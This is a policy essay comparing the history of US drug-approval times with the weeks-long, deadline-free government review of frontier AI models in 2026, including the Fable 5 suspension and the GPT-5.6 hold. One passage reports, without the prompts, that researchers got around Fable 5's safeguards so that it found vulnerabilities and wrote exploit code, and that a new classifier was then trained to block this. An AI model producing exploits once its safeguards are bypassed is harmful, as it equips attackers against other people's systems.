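The order is close to what Thomas would predict. The percentages exaggerate the pattern, because a lenient regulator approves minor local drugs that a strict one would have kept out of the count. But British companies also produced twice as many global drugs as Japanese ones, although Japan was the world's second-largest drug market.

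Regulation was only one of several differences between these countries. Japan did not grant patents on medicines themselves until 1976, and Italy not until 1978, so their companies had less reason to invent new medicines. Until 1967, a drug approved abroad and listed in an accepted handbook could go on sale in Japan without new trials, but foreign companies could not apply for approval themselves. Japanese companies therefore did well by licensing foreign drugs. Britain allowed higher profits to companies that exported, and counted their research in Britain as part of the investment on which they could earn a return. A country with weak patents, low prices and very strict approval might have had an industry no better than France's.

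Britain is also hard to use as an example of strictness, because in the drug-lag debate it was the quick and flexible country that let more unsafe drugs through. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if we separate the evidence a regulator demands from the time it takes to decide. Britain expected well-controlled trials and had independent academic experts judge them, but it still decided much faster than the FDA. According to research cited in *Divergent Paths to Drug Regulation*, the change to compulsory licensing added three to six months to the review of an application to sell a drug. Even if Thomas was right about demanding evidence, his argument does not justify the FDA's two-year reviews.

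Strict approval did protect established American companies from generic competition. Until 1984, makers of generic drugs had to run extensive new trials, and in 1980 generics made up only 2 percent of the American market. Cockburn and colleagues suggest that the resulting profits, which patients paid for, attracted more investment in research.

### Prices, public science and biotechnology

American companies did well in the 1990s for several reasons that had little to do with the FDA. The United States did not control drug prices, and its market grew much faster than those of Europe and Japan. Yarrow argued that governments often overlook that cheaper drugs today mean smaller rewards for inventing new ones. Light replied that European companies had remained productive despite lower prices at home.

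Both can be right, because prices, like approval rules, depend on where a drug is sold. A Swiss company gets American prices for the drugs it sells in America. High American prices therefore encourage drug research everywhere, and they favor American companies only to the extent that those companies sell a larger share of their drugs there than foreign companies do.

Public research gives a country a more local advantage. Funding for the National Institutes of Health, the main source of federal money for medical research, nearly tripled in real terms between 1970 and 1995. Anyone can read the published results, but companies gain more when their scientists work closely with university researchers. Cockburn and Henderson estimated that a company's research productivity could vary by as much as 30 percent depending on how well it used public science.

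France shows the same influence in the other direction. According to CSIS's *Renewing French Pharmaceutical Innovation*, French public spending on basic health research fell by 28 percent between 2011 and 2018, while spending in Britain and Germany rose. The French industry had been declining since long before 2011, so the cuts can't have started the decline.

The largest American gain came from biotechnology, which uses genetically altered cells to make proteins too complex to make by ordinary chemistry. American universities developed the key methods, and American investors were willing to fund small companies that tried to use them. American firms launched 32 more new drugs in 1993–2003 than in the previous eleven years, and biotech drugs account for 28 of the 32.

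The biotechnology industry started in the United States, where the scientists and investors were, even though the FDA was slow to approve drugs at the time. Many of the first companies chose proteins whose effects doctors already understood, such as insulin and human growth hormone, which made approval easier. Faster reviews in the 1990s probably helped the companies bring in money sooner.

There is strong evidence that American rules pushed early trials, first launches and some production abroad. The rules may also have contributed to the fall in America's share of research, but nobody has separated their effect from the effects of faster growth abroad and foreign governments' policies. There is little sign that American companies lost their place among the world's leading inventors of drugs. They might have done better under a faster system, but we cannot tell from the shares alone how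 much better.

### China

By 2025 the worry was about competition from China. Chinese companies were developing a large share of the world's new drug candidates, and Western companies were buying the rights to many of them. Many people credit China's fast early trials. In 2018 China began to let a company start a trial if the regulator had not objected within 60 working days, and in September 2025 it cut this to 30 working days for some innovative drugs. The FDA's waiting period has been 30 calendar days since 1970, so the official wait is still shorter in the United States. China's advantage comes more from lower costs, large hospitals that can recruit patients quickly, and rules that let doctors test some treatments, such as cell therapies, with only their own hospital's approval.

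In the 1970s, American companies tested their own drugs in foreign clinics and kept the profits. Now, when a Chinese laboratory discovers a drug, an American company has to buy it or compete with it. Easier early trials in the United States could help companies that do their research there. But a faster final review would help a Chinese drug as much as an American one, since both need FDA approval to reach American patients.

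A large share of candidates also does not guarantee a large share of successful drugs. American companies' share of new molecules entering American trials fell sharply in the late 1970s, but their share of the world's new drugs held up. Japan launched many new drugs in the 1980s, but few sold widely abroad. The comparable test for Chinese companies is how many of today's candidates win approval and find buyers outside China.

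## How the reforms shortened the wait and what they cost in safety

By the early 2000s most new medicines reached Americans before they reached Europeans. The FDA and Congress had spent two decades changing the order in which the agency reviewed drugs, the evidence it asked for and the number of reviewers. Some of these changes shortened the clinical phase and others shortened the review, and they carried different risks.

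### Important drugs first

After the congressional hearings of 1979, the FDA set up a fast track for important new drugs and relied more on foreign trials. It had already accepted some foreign data, so Gieringer overstates the change in writing that FDA policy had disallowed such data until then. The Reagan administration pushed for further streamlining. By Gieringer's account, the average review of an important drug fell by as much as 40 percent, to 19 months. According to *Divergent Paths to Drug Regulation*, the FDA had long interpreted the law as requiring every patient's case report form. In 1985 it relaxed that interpretation slightly, which cut some of the paperwork.

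Later figures make the fast track look less impressive. Among applications from 1975, important drugs took an average of 21 months, slightly longer than the rest. Among applications from 1987, priority drugs, which the FDA expected to improve on existing treatment, averaged 23 months, and the rest averaged 35. Important drugs were now faster than the rest, but mostly because the rest had slowed down. The 1975 average is somewhat too low, but important drugs probably moved little faster in the late 1980s than in the late 1970s.

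### AIDS and early access

The critics of the 1970s had complained about drugs that were already available abroad. People with AIDS had a different complaint, because in the mid-1980s no country had a drug that worked against the virus. They were dying while companies ran clinical trials of the first candidates.

The FDA approved the first of these, AZT, in March 1987, 25 months after laboratory tests first showed that it acted against HIV (Bate, 2023, *A Brief History of the US Drug Approval Process*). The same year, the agency opened a route for doctors to give experimental drugs to very sick patients outside the trials, and companies could still use the results in their applications. The FDA kept the route narrow because it could ruin the trials. Few patients will accept an even chance of a placebo if their doctor can give them the drug.

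For many patients this was too little. On October 11, 1988, more than a thousand demonstrators led by the activist group ACT UP surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland, and the police arrested about 175 of them. Eight days later the FDA announced that drugs for life-threatening diseases could win approval on the basis of phase II trials, without the large phase III trials that usually follow. It had been working on the plan since the summer, before the protest. But the protesters had removed one of the main reasons for official caution, because they could name the drugs they were missing and were on the evening news, while most victims of earlier delays had never heard of the drugs that might have helped them.

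### Accelerated approval

In 1992 the FDA created accelerated approval, which allows a company to sell a drug before anyone knows whether it does what patients want from it. The final outcome of a treatment, such as longer survival, can take years to measure. A surrogate endpoint is an early indicator that should predict that outcome. HIV destroys a type of white blood cell called the T-cell, for example, and patients with more T-cells get fewer infections, so a drug that raises the count will probably keep them alive longer. The process has four steps:

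1. The company shows in controlled trials that the drug improves the indicator.
2. The FDA approves the drug, if the disease is serious and patients lack a good alternative.
3. The company runs further trials, which measure the final outcome.
4. If those trials fail, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

Didanosine, which the FDA approved in 1991 largely on T-cell counts, is a better example than AZT of approving a drug on an indirect measure. Bate treats AZT as the case that proved this method, because it raised T-cell counts. But the evidence for AZT did not rest on T-cell counts alone, since its main trial had also recorded deaths: 19 among the 137 patients on placebo and one among the 145 on the drug.

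The time saved is the gap between a change in the indicator and a change in the outcome. If a drug shrinks tumors within six months but takes three years to show an effect on survival, patients can have it about two and a half years sooner. If the tumors shrink but patients live no longer, they have taken a useless drug for those years and until it is taken off the market, which can take years more. Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature births, won accelerated approval in 2011. The confirming trial showed no benefit in 2019, but the FDA didn't withdraw the drug until 2023.

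Accelerated approval therefore accepts weaker evidence at first. That may be a good bet for someone with a fatal disease and no other treatment, and Bate defends it on those grounds. The bet gets worse when the company has little reason to hurry with the later trials because it is already selling the drug.

### How user fees work

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act, also from 1992, was meant to shorten the wait for a decision without changing the standard of proof. Companies had complained for years about slow reviews, and the FDA had said Congress did not give it enough money for reviewers. Under the act, companies pay the FDA a fee when they apply to sell a drug and further fees each year for products on the market. The FDA uses the money to hire reviewers and in return accepts target dates for its decisions. By 2008 the fees paid for about half of the $680 million the agency spent on reviewing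 new drugs. Its drug center grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, though some of that growth came before the act.

The original targets were six months for priority drugs and 12 months for standard ones. In 1997 the target for standard drugs became ten months. The FDA promised to meet these targets for nine out of ten applications. It meets a target by making a decision on time, whether it approves the drug, lists problems the company must fix before approval, or rejects the application.

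If the FDA misses the date, the drug does not go on sale automatically, as it could have under the 1938 law. Instead, the penalty falls on the agency as a whole. Congress has to renew the act every five years, and if the FDA often misses its targets, it may lose tens of millions of dollars in fees and the staff they pay for. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) point out in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that once a drug has passed its date, the FDA has less reason to hurry with it, because the drug can no longer count towards the year's score.

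### How far review times fell

The FDA credited the fees when it announced record results for 1996. That year it approved 131 new drugs in a median of 15.4 months, down from 16.5 months the year before, as the FDA (1997) reported. But review times had been falling since well before the fees could have made much difference. Hamilton (1996), in *FDA Review Times*, gave a House subcommittee the GAO's figures for applications submitted from 1987 to 1992:

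| Year submitted | Average months to approval | Approved within 24 months | Approved by May 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 33 | 23% | 56% |
| 1988 | 30 | 27% | 58% |
| 1989 | 25 | 31% | 56% |
| 1990 | 25 | 29% | 54% |
| 1991 | 21 | 36% | 58% |
| 1992 | 19 | 39% | 52% |

The averages exaggerate the improvement because late approvals had more time to raise the figures for earlier years. Applications from 1987 had eight years to be approved, while those from 1992 had about three. The share approved within 24 months uses the same time limit for every year, and it still rose from 23 to 39 percent. Congress passed the act in October 1992, and the FDA needed time to collect the money and hire and train people, so the fees can explain only the end of this trend.

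The GAO found that reviews already averaged 19 months for applications submitted in 1992. Supporters of the act often describe its effect by year of approval, which hides the earlier progress. For instance, KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* repeats a newspaper's claim that the schedule cut the average review from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

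The wait kept getting shorter under the act. The median for drugs the FDA approved between 2014 and 2018 was 9.6 months, about half the 1994 figure for new molecules. The fees and targets are the most likely reason for much of this second drop.

### From lag to lead

In the mid-1990s many people still believed that Britain approved drugs much faster than the United States. The British agency reported that it assessed a new drug in 56 working days on average, while the FDA reported about 20 months. Hamilton explained that the 56 days covered only the first step. An expert committee then considered the drug, and it rejected or questioned 99 percent of applications from 1987 to 1989, so most companies had to answer objections or appeal. The whole process took a median of 30 months in Britain in the year to September 1994, against 18 in the United States in 1994. The averages were closer, at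 24 and 20 months.

By the mid-1990s, review times in the United States, Japan and the largest European countries were converging on about two years. The gap had closed because American reviews got faster while reviews in some of the countries Americans had envied got slower. This suggests that American failure was not the only cause of the drug lag.

In 1996 David Kessler, the FDA commissioner, and colleagues published a comparison of drug approvals in the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan. They looked at 214 drugs that had entered the world market between 1990 and 1994 and concluded that the FDA compared well. Of these, 58 had approval in both Britain and the United States. Another 29, a third of the British approvals in the sample, had approval in Britain but not in the United States, and the FDA considered none of them to be of major public health interest, according to *Drug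 approval faster in United Kingdom* (1997). The agency was judging its own record, and its commissioners had used the same argument since the 1970s.

Later comparisons by researchers outside the agency favored it more clearly. Nicholas Downing, Joseph Ross and colleagues at Yale studied drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 by the FDA, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) or Health Canada. For the 72 drugs that all three approved, the Pharmacy Times' *FDA Drug Approval Process Comparatively Speedy* reports median review times of 268 days at the FDA, 356 at the EMA and 366 in Canada. Of the drugs approved in both the United States and Europe, the United States approved 64 percent first. The team's update for 2011 to 2015 found a similar lead, though Fox News reported that it came only from drugs for cancer and blood diseases.

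The table shows these results alongside the older ones. The first row gives averages, the others give medians, and the samples differ, so only the direction of change means much.

| Drugs compared | FDA | Other regulator |
|---|---|---|
| 14 important drugs, 1970s | 23 months | Britain, 5 months |
| New molecules approved in 1994 | 18 months | Britain, 30 months |
| 72 drugs approved by all three agencies, 2001–10 | 9 months | EMA, 12 months |
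| Drugs approved 2011–15 | 10 months | EMA, 13 months |
| Drugs approved 2014–18 | 9.6 months | EMA, 14.1 months |

Faster review explains only part of the American lead. *Review Times For New Drugs And Submission Delays* covers 241 drugs that the FDA or the EMA approved from 2014 to 2018. By the end of 2022, the United States had approved 98 percent of them, Europe 85 percent and Japan 49 percent. Japan approved far fewer even though its regulator was slightly faster than the FDA, with a median review time of 9.2 months. Companies applied to the FDA first for 70 percent of the drugs and to some other regulators more than a year later. They tended to apply sooner where the market was larger. The American lead was also smaller for drugs with moderate or high medical value, so part of it is early access to drugs that add little.

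Americans now also have access to more new drugs than Germans do. *Availability of New Medicines in the US and Germany* (Blankart, Naci and Chandra, 2022) covers 599 new medicines, of which 92 percent were on sale in the United States and 80 percent in Germany. Only 49 were approved in Germany but not in the United States. For three quarters of these, the FDA had rejected the drug, the drug had since left the market, or Americans had an equivalent. In the 1970s Wardell could fill pages with useful drugs that Americans lacked, but his method would now produce a list of drugs that Germans lack.

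### Life-years gained and lost

*Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) is the best-known attempt to weigh the benefits of the user fee act against its harm. It used drug sales to estimate the value of getting drugs to market sooner. Companies gained $7 to $11 billion in profit and patients gained $7 to $20 billion, depending on how much pricing power the companies had. The paper converted the total into 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. It estimated that drugs submitted under the act and later withdrawn for safety reasons caused a loss of at most 56,000 life-years.

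They called this loss an extreme upper bound because they attributed every withdrawal to the act and assumed that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody. Both assumptions count against the act, so the finding that it did more good than harm looks secure.

The two sides of the comparison are less alike than they appear, because nobody counted the patients whom faster approval saved. The estimate of 140,000 to 310,000 life-years exactly equals the total gain, $14 to $31 billion, divided by $100,000 per year of life. More than a third of that gain is company profit, which doesn't directly prolong anyone's life. The patients' share is worth 70,000 to 200,000 life-years. That is still more than the 56,000 on the other side, but at the low end the margin is small.

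A bigger problem with the estimate of the harm is that it undercounts deaths from the painkiller Vioxx. The FDA approved Vioxx in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks. Philipson and colleagues counted 1,349 Vioxx deaths from the reports of bad reactions that doctors, patients and companies send to the FDA. Such reports miss most cases, especially when the reaction is as common as a heart attack. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues instead compared Californian patients on Vioxx with patients on similar painkillers, and estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 heart attacks nationwide. If 44 percent were fatal, as they thought, the drug killed about 39,000 to 62,000 people. Philipson and colleagues assumed that each Vioxx death took away 16.2 years of life, so the loss from this one drug would be 630,000 to 1 million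 life-years, at least twice the highest estimate of everything the act had gained.

A senior FDA official objected that these deaths came from a mathematical model that relied on a chain of assumptions. Even if the number is right, the user fee act may not have caused them. A slower FDA would probably have approved Vioxx too, because the danger became clear only after years of further study. If the act brought approval forward by one year and Merck would have withdrawn the drug on the same date regardless, the act is responsible for about a fifth of the harm, or 120,000 to 190,000 life-years, which is close to the patients' whole gain. If a later launch would also have meant a later withdrawal, the act caused almost none of the harm. The net effect of the whole reform thus depends on whether launching one painkiller later would have delayed its withdrawal, so neither the claim that benefits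 exceeded harm by a wide margin nor the claim that faster review did more harm than good holds up.

### Approvals just before the deadline

Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, looked for the act's effect more directly. If target dates made reviewers rush, the drugs they approved just before a target date should have turned out worse than other drugs approved under the same law. In March 2008 Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14 percent of the drugs approved just before a target date later had severe safety problems, compared with 3 percent of the others. A severe problem meant a withdrawal or a new "black box" warning, the strongest warning the FDA puts on a label.

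The FDA checked the data and found errors. Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five black box warnings, but replied that the FDA's own records had missed many more. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, after correction, 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline had such warnings, compared with 5 percent of the 226 others. The ratio fell from almost five to one to three to one. Only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second had warnings, so a few missing ones could change the ratio that much.

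Carpenter, with Chattopadhyay and other colleagues, returned to the question in 2012 with a larger sample. They first showed that the targets affected the timing of FDA decisions. Under the act, a priority drug still under review was eight times as likely to win approval in its sixth month as in its fourth, and the approval rate dropped sharply after the target passed. There was no such peak before the act. They then found that, among 337 drugs from the years of the act, those approved in the last two months before a target had 3.3 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, compared with other drugs.

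Carpenter and colleagues suspect the safety problems arise at the end of a review, when the FDA and the company settle the wording of the label and the plans for managing known risks. A rushed label would explain why the FDA later had to add warnings. Difficult drugs may also tend to use up all the available time, which could produce the same pattern. But drugs whose reviews ran past the target were presumably difficult too, and they belong to the safer comparison group.

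This evidence is about deadlines more than speed. The comparison group includes drugs that the FDA approved well ahead of the target, so the result does not mean that a short review is dangerous in itself. Studies of review speed disagree. Also in 2008, Olson found more serious reactions to drugs that had gone through review faster, while Grabowski and Wang found no significant link. An agency can reduce the rush before a deadline by letting reviews of a few difficult drugs run late, without going back to two-year reviews. The FDA began to apply its targets less strictly in the spring of 2008.

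### More reviewers or lower standards

The FDA did not approve a larger share of applications in the years when review times fell most steeply, as it should have if it had become faster by lowering its standards. According to the GAO, it approved 56 percent of the applications from 1987 and 52 percent of those from 1992. Lower standards could have left the approval rate unchanged if companies had sent in weaker applications in the hope of an easier review, but there is no sign that they did, and they were also answering the FDA's questions more quickly than before. In the following decade the FDA still sent many drugs back. RAPS (2012), a society for people who work in regulation, reported from the Yale study that the FDA approved 62 percent of applications in the first round of review and the EMA 96 percent. The two agencies count rounds differently, but the FDA's rate would not have been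 so low if it had been approving drugs with little scrutiny.

In Carpenter and colleagues' model of priority drug approvals, each additional employee at the drug center is associated with a 0.1 percent higher chance that a waiting drug is approved in any given month. Compounded over the 1,354 employees added between 1981 and 2005, this multiplies the monthly chance by almost four, though the factor could be anywhere from two to eight because the published coefficient is rounded. The model also includes a separate time trend that lowers the chance by 3.5 percent a year, and because staff numbers grew over the same period, the two effects are hard to separate. Still, this is decent evidence that adding staff made reviews faster.

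Standards of proof fell in some respects, but mostly in ways that shortened the trials. Accelerated approval replaced long trials with shorter ones. The FDA had generally required two convincing trials of a drug's effectiveness, but a 1997 law allowed it to accept one with other supporting evidence. *Divergent Paths to Drug Regulation* calls this a substantial shift. Running one trial instead of two may save a company years, but it shortens the FDA's review only by the time it takes to read the second trial.

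Review times probably fell mostly because management improved before 1992 and more reviewers worked to target dates afterward, without a change in the standard of proof. Faster review did reduce safety, but the harm seems to have been concentrated in decisions rushed at the end. The clinical phase became years shorter largely because regulators accepted less evidence, which left patients with the risk that a drug would not work.

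### Priority vouchers

The FDA's latest attempt to speed up review goes much further. Under the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, announced in June 2025, the agency promises a decision within one or two months of the final application instead of the usual ten to twelve. The company must submit the manufacturing data and draft label at least 60 days before the final application. Reviewers from different specialties read the file in advance and discuss it in a one-day meeting, instead of each office reviewing its own part, as is usual. The agency can take longer if the data are incomplete or complicated. It named the first nine recipients in October 2025 and was still adding more in 2026.

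Parts of this answer complaints that Wardell and the GAO's auditors made in the 1970s, and they need no change in the evidence.

But the vouchers differ from the user fee act in two ways that matter for safety. The act sped up reviews by funding more reviewers. The vouchers brought no comparable new money, and they came a few months after the government had announced 3,500 job cuts at the FDA, though it said it would spare drug reviewers. If the staff stays the same size, other drugs may wait while reviewers work on the chosen ones, as ordinary drugs did in the 1980s. The FDA also chooses the drugs partly for reasons other than medical need. A company can qualify by making a drug in the United States or by lowering its price, and neither makes the drug easier to judge in a month.

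The first approval under the program, in December 2025, was for an American-made version of Augmentin XR, an antibiotic that doctors already knew well. The FDA could decide quickly on such a drug with little risk. A new molecule is a harder test of the program, because its rare reactions may not have shown up in trials.

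## How long AI models wait for review today

The FDA's review times are on record, but there is no comparable record for AI models. The evidence so far consists of an executive order, a framework that the White House has kept private, and what companies and officials disclosed about two releases in June 2026. It suggests that the wait lasts weeks and has no fixed end.

### What the June order provides

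President Trump's order of June 2, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about defending computer systems. Section 3 deals with new AI models. It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

1. ask the government whether a model in development is a "covered frontier model";
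2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
3. help choose those partners, who would get the model early and use it to protect critical infrastructure.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as covered, based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would therefore not count if it were only mediocre at hacking.

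The order's 30 days end when the company releases the model to trusted partners. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may then have the model before its public release, so a company that followed every step could hold a model back from the public for more than 30 days. It could also lose no time, because 30 days is the maximum and the company can run its own tests during those days.

Unlike the 1938 drug law, with its 60-day rule, the order also sets no deadline for a decision, because the government formally has nothing to decide. The order includes no passing score and no procedure for a model whose results alarm the testers.

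The last clause of section 3 states that nothing "in this section" authorizes a mandatory license or clearance for releasing a model. Agencies therefore can't use section 3 to set up a licensing system, but the clause doesn't ban licensing or limit any powers they may have under other laws. The order's final section adds that the order gives nobody a right to sue the government.

### The May draft and the August framework

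The draft that Trump declined to sign in May was almost the same as the order he later signed, and it had the same clause on licensing. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed it in full. The main difference is that the draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access instead of 30. Industry representatives had argued that the longer period would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Gizmodo also says that David Sacks reportedly warned Trump that a voluntary process might one day become mandatory.

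The agencies finished the framework in early August. As Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out, the order classifies the cyber benchmark and the threshold for coverage but not the framework itself. Outsiders had expected to see the framework, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that the White House still had not released it. It was still unreleased on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what the public did not know, including which models the framework covers.

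Most of what is publicly known about the framework comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relies on unnamed people who knew about the White House's August 4 meetings with companies. By their account, the framework covers closed models, which developers keep on servers they control, if the models have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It doesn't clearly define either term. It leaves out open models, which anyone can download, even though a developer can't take an open model back once people have copies.

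Officials from several parts of the government help review the models. Only some employees may use the models, which stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who has used them. These precautions protect the company's secrets, but they could slow the testing. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the meetings agreed to the arrangement.

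### How much of the testing is delay

A month of government testing may delay a model's release by less than a month. The government can measure how good a model is at hacking while it is still in development, without delaying its release. Once the model is finished, the company tests it and its safeguards, and would do much of this without government involvement. After the tests, the company may have to wait for a decision.

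Developers describe the second stage only roughly. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that in the weeks before the model's launch, the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private firms spent thousands of hours in total trying to break its safeguards. That much work can fit into a few weeks, since 25 people working full time would get through 3,000 hours in three. OpenAI says it spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of three models it announced that June. Neither company gives a start date or says how long the government's share of the work took.

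The delay depends mainly on when the government's tests begin. Suppose a company finishes a model on day 0 and needs three weeks for its own tests, so it would normally launch on day 21. The government needs 30 days for its tests.

| Government tests begin | Government tests end | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before the model is finished | Day 16 | None |
| On the day the model is finished | Day 30 | 9 days |
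| After the company's own tests | Day 51 | 30 days |

Axios reports that in August officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release, which pushes those models towards the bottom of the table. The officials had a good reason, because testers can measure a model's raw abilities early but can't test its safeguards until the company has built them, which may be late. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's cyber safeguards in the month before launch.

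A sensible process would test a model's abilities during development and its safeguards at the end. Wardell wanted the FDA to spread out its reviews in much the same way.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It also gave a small number of partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defending computer systems. On June 12, Anthropic received a government order to cut off every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

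The Commerce Department had used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. It did not need the executive order to do this, so the order's clause on licensing was no obstacle. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It also argues that export controls are poorly suited to this purpose, because they normally target a defined use, such as building a weapon, whereas the department's order suspended a whole service for a class of people.

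The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. It tested eight other models on the exploit, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. The Atlantic Council reports that more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter.

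The government never published its evidence, so most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had the most to lose. According to the Atlantic Council, an unnamed senior White House official told Politico that officials had pleaded with the company for hours to cooperate and used export controls only when that failed. If so, Anthropic had some warning, and the two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was.

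Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It says the classifier stops the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and the public got Fable 5 back on July 1. (The Atlantic Council counts 19 days because it includes the last day.) In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, among other things, according to DW's description of a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

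The 18 days are a poor measure of how long government review takes. The government had already helped test Fable 5 before its launch. The order interrupted a product that was on sale, and the 18 days include an argument about whether there was a problem. Still, the episode suggests that a company can fix one specific weakness, and the government can check the fix, in less than three weeks. That was probably close to the fastest possible pace, since Anthropic had every reason to hurry while its best product was offline.

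The episode is better evidence of how predictable review is than of how long it takes. Fable 5 had been through weeks of voluntary testing with the government's help, but this protected it for only three days. A drug company can also lose a product after approval, but it knows which agency will decide and roughly what evidence the agency will want. Anthropic, by contrast, said the letter gave no details of the government's concern.

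The harm to customers is hard to judge. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but customers had only had it for three days and could go back to the older models. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding than the old one, so part of the harm continued after access returned. *Fable's Return and Fallout* mentions that some users complained the model had become worse.

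There are no good figures for the effect on rivals either. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought that competition from GPT-5.6 Sol had forced Anthropic to keep Fable 5 in its subscription plans instead of charging for it separately as it had intended. A strong rival would have put the same pressure on Anthropic even without the suspension. GPT-5.6 Sol had also just been delayed.

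### GPT-5.6 and the first known hold before release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, but the government asked it to limit the launch. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. Axios' source said the government made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability, and denied that the administration was becoming stricter in general.

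*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI complied and released a preview to about 20 government-approved organizations. Holmberg (2026) reports in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the White House cleared a full launch after technical tests and talks with the company's executives, and that OpenAI scheduled the launch for July 9. The public therefore waited 13 days longer than OpenAI had intended.

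OpenAI's 13-day wait measures the delay from review much better than the Fable 5 suspension does. OpenAI had finished the tests it considered necessary and was ready to launch, so the government caused nearly all of the wait. Testing continued during the preview, so we can't tell how much of that time went to testing and how much to waiting for officials to agree. This is also a single case from before the framework existed, when the agencies had no settled procedure. They may have become faster since, or slower now that more of them take part.

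The table lists these waits alongside one from drug approval. The two windows are upper limits from the texts, and the other three figures are actual waits.

| Wait | Length | Who had the product meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, held before full release | 13 days | About 20 organizations |
| Fable 5, suspended after release | 18 days | No outside users |
| Window in the June order | Up to 30 days before trusted partners | Developer and government |
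| Window in the May draft | Up to 90 days before trusted partners | Developer and government |
| FDA review of drugs approved 2014–18 | 9.6 months (median) | Mostly trial patients |

The FDA's figure excludes the years of human trials before review, and the 13 days exclude the weeks OpenAI spent on its own tests. Measured this way, the typical drug waited more than 20 times as long for its decision as GPT-5.6 did. But a model goes out of date much sooner than a drug, so each day of delay takes up a larger share of its useful life. If a model stays current for 10 to 15 months, GPT-5.6 lost 3 to 4 percent of that time, and a full 90 days would have taken up 20 to 30 percent.

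### Whether the system is still voluntary

Critics from different political camps think the government now effectively licenses frontier models. The Foundation for American Innovation made this argument in *What Should Be Done* (2026) on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, and the Center for American Progress made it after the August meetings in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI was free to refuse the government's request, but the government had just forced its main rival's best model offline. The Center also objects that officials could favor some companies without outsiders noticing.

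Those who call this licensing are right about the pressure, since both companies needed the government's agreement that June before the public could use their models. But "licensing" suggests a more regular system, in which applicants can read the rules and usually have some way to appeal. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director sets the standard for coverage and also decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch mistakes.

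For a company planning a launch, the lack of a deadline may be worse than the 13-day wait. OpenAI could tell customers only that general release would come "in the coming weeks". Once the user fee act gave the FDA target dates, drug companies at least knew when to expect an answer.

### What mandatory review would add

Anthropic itself wants a law, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory review in an essay that June. In its statement on the withdrawal of Fable 5, the company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but it did not say how many days the process should take. After the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and to provide staff and computing power for the testing. These measures could shorten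 a mandatory review too.

The Atlantic Council's proposal is more detailed, but it mainly concerns models that are already on sale. CAISI would lead the evaluations, and the Commerce Department's export control bureau could restrict a model only after CAISI had issued a written finding of a problem. To suspend a model in an emergency, the executive branch would need written findings of broad, ongoing harm and would have to send them to Congress within 48 hours. The suspension would end after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it.

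The 30-day limit would not have brought Fable 5 back any sooner, since the controls lasted only 18 days. An appeal might have, because Anthropic could have argued that weaker models did the same thing, and the government would have had to answer in writing.

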